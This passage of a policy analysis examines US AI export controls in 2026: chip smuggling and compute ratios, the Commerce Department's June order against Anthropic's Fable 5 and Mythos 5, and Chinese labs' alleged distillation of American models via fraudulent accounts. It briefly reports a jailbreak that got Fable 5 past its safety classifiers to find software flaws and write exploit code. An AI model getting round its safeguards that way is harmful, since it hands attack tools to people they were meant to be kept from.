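Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts smuggling higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it collected indictments and news reports that alleged the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It assumed that investigators catch about a quarter of the traffic, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles.

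The largest cases show how much depends on a few companies. American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent servers on to China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's servers. Trade figures provide separate evidence, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

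#### The ratio between the two countries

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours strict controls, estimated how many of the AI chips made in 2026 each country would get under different policies. Its *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) looks at the B30A, a half-size Blackwell that Nvidia wanted to sell in China. The estimate measures compute in units of one B300 chip. American companies would design 6.89 million units' worth of chips, and customers in the United States would get 75% of what did not go to China. Chinese companies would make 167,000 units. With no exports and no smuggling, the ratio is

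(0.75 × 6,890,000) ÷ 167,000 ≈ 31

If smugglers brought 4% of the American chips into China, the country would have about 443,000 units instead of 167,000, and the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12. A fairly small amount of smuggling removes most of the advantage because China makes so few chips of its own. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) repeats the calculation for the H200.

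| Policy for 2026 | American compute as a multiple of Chinese |
|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling (B30A study) | 31 |
| No exports, some smuggling (B30A study) | 11–12 |
| Nvidia sells B30As up to its old share of sales in China (B30A study) | About 4 |
| All American chip companies sell freely (B30A study) | 0.9 (China ahead by 1.1 to 1) |
| No exports, no smuggling (H200 study) | 21–49 |
| Nvidia sells H200s without limit (H200 study) | 1.2–6.7 |

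The ranges in the H200 study depend on how much China would buy and on whether American labs can use the Blackwells' faster 4-bit arithmetic. Because Beijing held back H200 purchases, 2026 has probably been closest to the second row. AI Frontiers gives a similar ratio, between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

However, these ratios leave out rented chips. ChinaTalk's total would give Chinese companies about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers have sold worldwide. If American companies had three-quarters of the rest, as the Institute for Progress assumes for new chips, they would have between four and five times as much compute as Chinese companies. If the November rule ended all Chinese rentals and American companies took the same share of the freed chips, they would have about 7.5 times as much. This rough calculation suggests that rented chips matter at least as much as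 smuggled ones.

### Chinese models trained on restricted chips

In November 2026 a research group called Unemployment Labs published a way to identify the type of chip used to train an open-weight model. Before training, a program fills the model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processing units the chip has. Nvidia's H100 and H200 have 132, while its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. Traces of this arrangement survive training, so the researchers recreated the starting numbers for different chips and checked which set matched the published weights.

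Barik reports in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* that the researchers tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. Six Chinese models from 2026 matched Blackwell chips: two from DeepSeek, two from Moonshot AI, and one each from MiniMax and Ant Group. The researchers estimated that five training runs had used about 12,000 Blackwells in total, plausibly between 7,000 and 22,000. That averages 2,400 per run, at least seven times the limit in the November rule, though the researchers said they weren't confident in these counts.

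The fingerprint identifies the chips that created a model's starting numbers, so a lab could in principle have trained the model on another type of chip. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* says the study does not establish where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. Renting the chips abroad was apparently legal when the labs built these models. American officials have made more specific accusations without publishing technical evidence. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in July that Moonshot had obtained servers with Blackwell chips and used others in Thailand. Another official told Reuters that DeepSeek had Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, according to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release*.

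The six models include DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which CAISI and Raschka used to measure how many months China is behind. People who cite the short lag as proof that chip controls fail are therefore partly right, because Chinese labs evidently got the chips. But the lag is weak evidence of what these labs could do if the controls worked.

### Do the controls slow Chinese labs or help them?

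Chinese developers say they lack chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was not money but the ban on advanced chips. The Institute for Progress found that Chinese technology companies repeatedly named chips as their greatest bottleneck. The 2026 price rises at MiniMax and Z.ai, which could not meet demand, are evidence that the shortage is real, although a company might exaggerate a shortage to win subsidies or looser controls. Researchers can't run experiments on chips that are serving customers, so a shortage in deployment can slow development too.

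#### Efficiency

Critics of the controls argue that a shortage of chips led Chinese labs to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek and others have favoured models that use only a small part of their parameters at a time, and so need less computing power to train and run. If the controls caused this, they may have made Chinese labs stronger competitors.

But there is little evidence that Chinese labs have become more efficient than American ones. The Institute for Progress counts DeepSeek's efficiency among China's strengths, but credits the company only with matching its American competitors. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ operations to train suggests that American labs are efficient too. American labs work hard on efficiency even without a shortage imposed by law, because more efficient methods let them do more with the chips they have. They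 can also read the methods that Chinese labs publish. If two labs are equally efficient and one has five times as many chips, it can run about five times as many experiments. Scarcity may have made Chinese labs inventive, but they would probably have made at least as much progress with more chips.

Chinese labs can be only a few months behind American labs despite having much less compute, because spillovers from American work let them skip many failed experiments. Controls on chips alone should therefore delay a follower by less than one would expect from the gap in compute.

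#### Chinese chips

The other objection is that export controls help Chinese chipmakers in the long run. Without Nvidia's products, Chinese companies have to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, which gain money and experience. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen below 60% and that Chinese chipmakers had delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that strict controls may be ineffective and needlessly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. The argument relied partly on a claim that AI progress had levelled off, which the strong models of 2026 have contradicted, but the point about lost sales does not depend on that claim.

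Chip counts overstate how much AI compute China produces. Alibaba's chip division has sold about 470,000 chips, but ChinaTalk estimates that they provide only as much compute as 70,500 H100s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. According to the Institute for Progress, every Huawei AI chip that outside analysts had taken apart by October 2025 contained processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, which Huawei had stockpiled before the rules tightened.

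The controls on chipmaking equipment explain much of this weakness. The Institute for Progress estimated that the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity to make advanced processors in 2025, after adjusting for quality. Reports put the share of chips that are usable at 5–20% for Huawei and 60–80% for Nvidia's Blackwells. If the shares are 12.5% and 60%, the advantage in usable chips is more than 170 to 1. The chip controls increase demand for Huawei's products, but the equipment controls keep Huawei from meeting it. Washington could in theory keep the equipment controls and drop the chip controls. Chinese labs would then get more compute immediately, while Chinese chipmakers would still struggle to expand.

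Whether American chip sales would hold back Huawei depends on Beijing, which has shown that it will protect domestic chipmakers even when the United States allows sales. The Institute for Progress predicted in 2025 that Chinese restrictions on Nvidia chips would be short-lived and that companies would want H200s in large numbers. It was probably right about demand, but Beijing limited the orders in 2026 and accepted slower progress by its own labs. If a government is willing to do this, the United States can't rely on chip sales to keep that government's companies dependent, and refusing to sell isn't the main cause of the government's drive for self-sufficiency.

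While factories are working at full capacity, sales to China can also delay the supply of chips to American labs. Institute for Progress researchers calculated that producing 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 of the much more powerful B200s, because both use the same scarce memory. Nvidia had already made 250,000 H200s for China.

On balance, the controls have probably slowed Chinese labs, mostly since late 2023, though less than American officials intended. Nobody has measured the delay in months, because that would require knowing what the labs would have built with unlimited chips. The controls could lose their force once China can make good chips in quantity. Huawei does not plan to have a chip that matches the H200 before the end of 2027, and making it in large numbers would take longer.

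### The AI Diffusion Rule: chips in return for security

All these controls withhold chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, also tried to use access to chips as an incentive. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the rule's aims included putting "critical security and trust standards" in place as other countries built their AI industries.

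The rule required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, but relaxed the requirement depending on the country. Buyers in 18 places, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could get chips fairly freely. According to the JD Supra summary, some of these buyers had to certify that they would not pass on or rent out the chips outside those places. Countries under an arms embargo, including China, remained shut out. Most countries fell in between and could each buy only a limited number of chips.

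A data-centre operator could get more chips by becoming a "validated end user". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* explains that companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get a single authorisation to build around the world, while others could apply country by country. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that both groups had to meet conditions on security and on who could use the chips. To expand, an operator in India or Brazil would have had to protect its servers and the models on them. In effect, the rule used the supply of chips to impose procedures on foreign companies. Small orders needed no licence, and the limit for these was more than twice the amount that triggers the 2026 rule.

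The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, a step towards restricting models themselves.

No company ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. The deadline was 15 May 2025, almost four months after President Trump took office, and two days before it the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia had campaigned against the rule, calling it an overreach that would weaken American leadership, according to Computer Weekly's *AI chip restrictions limit Nvidia H20 China exports*. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would have stifled American innovation, and officials also objected that it treated dozens of friendly countries as second-class partners. BIS formally abolished it in the November 2026 rule.

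So no one can know whether foreign operators would have accepted the bargain. They had good reason to, since no other country could supply comparable chips in quantity. But its conditions were meant to prevent theft and diversion, and would not have required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. The bargain was not open to Chinese labs, and would have affected them mainly by reducing the supply of smuggled and rented chips.

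The Trump administration has made its own deals with individual countries. In July 2026 BIS let approved companies import advanced chips into the United Arab Emirates without a licence, under a framework that commits the Emirates to matching investments in American data centres. The closest the administration has come to a similar offer to China is allowing H200 sales on condition of customer screening and product testing. These conditions are modest, but Beijing still discouraged its companies from accepting the offer.

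China might have responded differently to a better chip, since Chinese technology companies privately called the B30A a "good deal" at half the price of a full Blackwell. Washington could ask for more in return for such a chip, perhaps including safety tests. But the Institute for Progress estimates that selling the B30A in large quantities would cut the American advantage in new compute to about four to one. A lab would also have much less reason to keep its side of the agreement once it had received its chips.

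## The June 2026 order against Anthropic

Chip controls limit the hardware foreign labs can use. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department also tried to limit who could use two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the first time it had enforced export controls on an AI model. The order lasted less than three weeks and applied to Anthropic, not to any foreign lab. It could therefore affect AI development abroad only indirectly, through customers, investors and governments that now had a new reason to avoid depending on American AI.

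### From release to recall

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered such a model too dangerous for general use under any existing safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that check requests and answers) to block hacking tasks.

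Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as narrow and the flaws as minor and already known.

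At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any "foreign person", anywhere in the world, access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, except lawful permanent residents, and so included some of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

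On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign staff. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5, which had remained unavailable until then, returned to users worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations. In September its successor, Mythos 5.1, was still available only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

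Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing before release, and Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments. Within three weeks, the order had changed how an American lab tests and releases its models.

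Foreign labs with similar models faced no such pressure. Anthropic reported that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the order before Congress in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026).

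### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which BIS privately tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never for anything as broad as all foreign use of a product.

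Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS's regulations also let it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities make this risk real, but finds no precedent for using these grounds to restrict every foreigner in every country.

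The bigger doubt is whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model. Sending the weights abroad would probably count as an export, but Fable 5's users only send prompts to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not "release" it. If BIS could already restrict remote access, the pending Remote Access Security Act would be largely unnecessary.

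The government could answer that access lets a rival distil the model, so selling answers gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review objects that the regulations already reject similar reasoning about ordinary software. Showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that computers run is not an export, even though engineers can, with enough effort, work out much of the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, under which a model's answer is itself controlled technology if it contains information needed to make or use something on the control list, such as attack software. This theory supports restricting dangerous answers better than it supports banning all answers. A complete ban would make sense only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which was disputed.

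The courts may not settle the matter soon. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which removed most of what the company wanted the court to block. In a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of Congress, including the FRONTIER Act's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had meanwhile asked whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability and whether Commerce had skipped a required consultation with other agencies. Kessler said that the kind of letter Commerce had sent did not require such a consultation. The FRONTIER Act might not prevent a similar order, because it limits only orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, and Lutnick relied on the risk of military espionage.

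The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had offered a clearer legal basis for controlling models, but only the weights of the most advanced closed ones. According to the National Law Review, it also applied to such weights wherever a lab trained them, if the data centre was built around American chips. An Indian lab could have needed Washington's permission to export its own model. BIS never enforced this, although the text was still in its regulations when Lutnick sent his letter. The rule would have had little effect on Chinese labs that publish their weights, because it covered only closed models.

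### GLM-5.2 and the timing of its release

Z.ai opened its GLM-5.2 model to subscribers of its programming service on 13 June, the day after the order. According to GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model* (2026), Z.ai set the opening for 17:21, apparently a reference to the time Anthropic received Lutnick's letter. The announcement mentioned leading models that "suddenly become unavailable". Z.ai published the weights on 16 June, and SemiAnalysis quotes the company as saying the model has "no regional limits".

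In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) see this release as a response to the order. They say the same of an open model that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a day later, and of one that the Japanese lab Sakana advertised as free of export-control risk. This is convincing as a description of the marketing. The models themselves must have been largely finished when the order was issued, because a model with 753 billion parameters can't be trained that quickly. GLM-5.2 also followed GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 in a regular series.

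Z.ai may have moved the launch forward by a few days. It had published no weights or benchmark results by 14 June, according to *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (The Context, 2026), and this would fit a hurried announcement. But a company might also choose to give paying subscribers a model first. The order certainly gave GLM-5.2 a better chance to attract users, because nobody could use Fable 5 for two weeks. Fable 5 was the only model ranked above GLM-5.2 on a leaderboard for web programming, according to *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (Willison, 2026).

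Investors may have given Z.ai a more lasting benefit. Its shares rose by more than 30% after the order, as *U.S. Anthropic ban opens door for open-source AI, particularly from China* reported, and in July it sold new shares for HK$31.4 billion. Suppose that the order caused a rise of 30%, that the rise lasted until July, and that Z.ai would have sold the same number of shares anyway. The order would then account for

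31.4 − (31.4 ÷ 1.3) ≈ HK$7.2 billion

That is about three times what Z.ai spent on research in the first half of 2026. The true figure is probably much smaller, since investors were also reacting to GLM-5.2 itself. Even so, a higher share price is the most plausible way the order could have helped a Chinese lab pay for research. Any such help had not visibly sped up Z.ai's research by August. GLM-5.3, announced that month, uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and improves only the later stages of training.

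### Allied governments and their plans

The order alarmed America's allies. At a G7 lunch attended by President Trump, Emmanuel Macron warned that an American power to "turn off the switch" would damage American AI companies as well as the economies that build on them. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", according to The Decoder. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the EU had to negotiate with the White House to regain access, which even its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had lost.

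Much of what European politicians then called for was already under way. The Commission had published a plan for technological independence on 3 June, nine days before the order. The plan aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, and would triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan (2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*) notes that the Commission had not yet confirmed where the money would come from. Kerry (2026, *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*) counts about 135 national AI projects with public funding from 46 countries, too many for governments to have started them all in June.

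The order gave these plans more urgency and prompted some new proposals. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Such a group could eventually create a frontier lab outside the United States and China, and an American rule would have less influence over it. But the proposal had no budget or timetable in June.

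Kerry expects the distrust to last. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed American surveillance of internet traffic, and he saw European customers look for alternatives to American technology. The Obama administration changed its surveillance rules, but the EU's highest court still struck down two data-transfer agreements with the United States. Despite this distrust, the EU still relies on other countries for more than 80% of its technology, by Nolan's figures.

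Countries that want their own models also tend to build them on foreign ones. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore moved its national model to a Qwen base. Others build on American open-weight models. A government that decides against using Claude may therefore help make Qwen a standard without creating a new frontier lab or paying Alibaba anything.

### Whether customers moved

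Some businesses said they were looking for alternatives. The Information reported that developers felt burned after building on Fable 5 and were more interested in open models. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reported that Microsoft and other companies were considering how to offer Chinese models. But neither report compares what customers bought before and after the order.

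Usage figures suggest that the main shift started much earlier. Graylin and Rosenwasser trace the rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter to late 2024, when those models had less than 2% of the traffic. Price explains at least part of that rise. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $30. Price also seems to have limited demand for Fable 5. Gizmodo's *Businesses Are Shunning Anthropic’s Fable 5 for Cheaper Models* cites payment data from 70,000 companies in which Fable 5 accounted for only 11% of spending on Anthropic's models, and attributes this to cheaper alternatives.

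### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States had restricted exports of powerful software before. Until 1996 it classed most encryption as a munition, and companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one used by the export version of the Netscape web browser in about eight days. Netscape sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys, which would take 2⁸⁸ times as many attempts to break. Companies can easily split some products between markets in this way, as with Apple's separate AI features for China.

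In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's control list. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a product that the American government could unlock. Commerce dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998. That same year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days.

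By then foreign companies were selling strong encryption themselves. Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in their June 1999 survey, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations*. At least 167 of these used strong methods that the American rules restricted. The researchers judged foreign products comparable in quality to American ones on average.

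In January 2000 the Clinton administration allowed companies to export consumer encryption of any strength to most countries after a single technical review. One important reason was that American software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors. Online shopping also needed secure connections, and a majority of House members had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. A federal appeals court had ruled in 1999 that encryption source code was protected speech, though it later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case.

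Frontier AI is much harder to reproduce than encryption, though critics of the Anthropic order can reasonably point to this history. The mathematics of strong encryption was public, and one skilled programmer could turn it into a product on an ordinary computer. Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips and a lot of money. The United States and China hold about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI figures that Nolan cites, so 35 countries could not match Fable 5 as they matched American encryption. A closed model is also easier to withhold, because Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 from its own servers, whereas anyone with a copy of an encryption program could pass it on.

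A modern equivalent of the 1999 survey would count the foreign models that can do what the restricted model does. Anthropic had found at least one, Kimi K2.7, that could match it on the exploit in Amazon's report. There may have been none that matched the full abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. If so, an export control on Mythos 5 would withhold something foreigners could not get elsewhere, which was much less true of strong encryption by 1999.

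### The case for such orders, and against

Open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by several months. Limiting Mythos 5 to trusted users could give them that time to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers got a comparable tool. A letter is also faster than a normal rulemaking, which could take longer than the lead lasts. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, accept that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages if its safeguards failed.

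Supporters can add that limiting access might slow distillation, because rivals would have fewer answers to train their own models on. CEPA also sees a reason to move from controlling chips to controlling models, since China has found ways around the chip controls. At the G7 summit, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the newest models. The United States could offer that access on the condition that partners adopt security standards or safety tests, much as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done with chips. Allied governments would have good reason to accept, since they had just seen what losing access was like.

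The June order was a poor way to get these benefits. It took Fable 5 away from ordinary users and Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant to help, over an exploit that weaker models could reproduce. It also threatened to keep foreign researchers away from the models they were building. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. Many of these people are citizens or permanent residents, so Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the problem when they conclude that a ban would lock out most of the labs' engineers. But losing even a minority of its researchers could slow a lab down, and some of them might join a foreign competitor.

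Chinese labs probably lost less than American allies did. Anthropic's terms already barred these labs from using Claude, and any lab that got around those terms could have got around a nationality check too. Only the complete shutdown reliably kept such users out, and Anthropic could not continue that for long without giving up its customers. The administration was also willing to sell China H200 chips. Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress said that banning Fable 5 while selling China the chips it needs to build its own version was "a gift to China".

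## Copying from American models

Supporters of the June order could argue that it denied Chinese labs a source of answers for training their own models. The more China's progress depends on American progress, the more this matters, and the more an American slowdown would also slow China.

### What a student model gains

In distillation, a strong model (the teacher) answers a large set of questions. The developer discards the bad answers and trains a weaker model (the student) to reproduce the rest. In the original method, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean published in 2015, a student that classified images or speech learned to match the probability that the teacher gave each possible label. The equivalent for a language model is the probability of every possible next word. Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies that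 sell access to closed models don't reveal these probabilities, so competitors can learn only from the text. The most useful text is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, but American companies now mostly hide that reasoning.

Early attempts to copy a model this way were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters rated the copies as competitive with ChatGPT. However, tests showed that the copies had learned ChatGPT's style but little of its ability on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover.

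DeepSeek had much more success in January 2025 with its own reasoning model, R1, as the teacher. It trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing R1's reasoning. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher, the model solved only 47%. But DeepSeek owned R1 and could read all its reasoning, and reading the teacher's reasoning is harder for a lab copying from Claude or GPT.

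A student model also needs a good base model, which takes a lot of computing power to train. Distillation helps mainly with fine-tuning, in which the model learns from finished examples. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model has to learn from its own attempts rather than another model's. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing power in this stage.

Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that copying helps most when a lab enters a new field, such as advanced physics, and needs a first set of examples. He thinks copying is contributing less overall, because more of a model's final ability now comes from reinforcement learning. The strongest model isn't always the best one to copy.

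Copying costs less than discovery because the follower doesn't pay for failed attempts. If a lab tries ten equally expensive ways to make a model better at using software tools and one succeeds, a follower can train on the successful model's answers without paying for the nine failures. Lambert adds that paid access to a model substitutes for chips, since a company that can't get more computing power can still buy answers produced on someone else's chips.

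### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had systematically collected its models' outputs despite its restrictions, according to Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators accusing Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*.

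The numbers had grown by September. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes campaigns by seven Chinese labs and attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. Moonshot accounted for more than 23 million in the same months, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

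Lambert assumed that each exchange in the February report contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The table applies his assumption to the later figures too.

| Lab | Anthropic's report | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | 13 million | 130–325 billion |
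| Moonshot | September 2026 | 23 million | 230–575 billion |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | 151 million | 1.5–3.8 trillion |

For comparison, Olmo 3, an open American model that Lambert worked on, was fine-tuned on 20 billion tokens of examples. MiniMax could have collected at least six times as much. DeepSeek's exchanges would have supplied less than a fifth as much as Olmo 3 used, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. But DeepSeek may have taken much more from other American companies.

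The answers cost little compared with research. At $30 per million tokens, the price of GPT-5.5's output, the high estimate for MiniMax comes to

325,000 million tokens × $30 per million ≈ $10 million

This is about 5% of what MiniMax spent on research and development in the first nine months of 2025.

Anthropic says that besides collecting training data from Claude, Alibaba used it to build training environments and research model designs. This kind of help could eventually matter more than distillation, because American models are getting better at AI research.

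Anthropic has a commercial interest in these accusations and wants stricter chip controls, but its counts of exchanges are still fairly good evidence that the labs valued Claude's answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The counts are much weaker evidence of what the labs gained. Anthropic wrote in February that the labs' advances depended "in significant part" on American models. In September it said its own research had found significant improvements from fewer exchanges than the labs collected, but it gave no figures.

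### The September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and said it considerably shortened their development time. The public advisory does not measure this effect, though the agencies may have classified evidence.

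Some of the dates in the advisory don't fit its claims. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek had first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the next month, so the two American models could have contributed only to later versions of V3 and R1.

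The agencies also called DeepSeek's estimate of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The estimate may omit the cost of data from older models such as GPT-4o, but V3 could not have been trained on data from models that did not yet exist. The models Moonshot allegedly distilled include gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published under a licence allowing almost any use.

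The claim about Kimi K3 is also doubtful. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said in July that Moonshot had distilled Fable 5 to develop K3, but he did not explain how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). The agencies repeated the accusation in September. Because of the June order, Fable 5 had been available for fewer than 20 days when K3 came out. Lambert concluded that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though it could help later models. Moonshot could have used some of Fable's answers at the very end of training, but those answers can't explain most of K3's abilities.

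The advisory's claim about Z.ai is more plausible. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies found Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

### The dispute over how much copying matters

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when the US Commerce Department raised it at talks in Chengdu in July. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but promised nothing specific, according to *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV. Distillation is also common in other countries and is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors.

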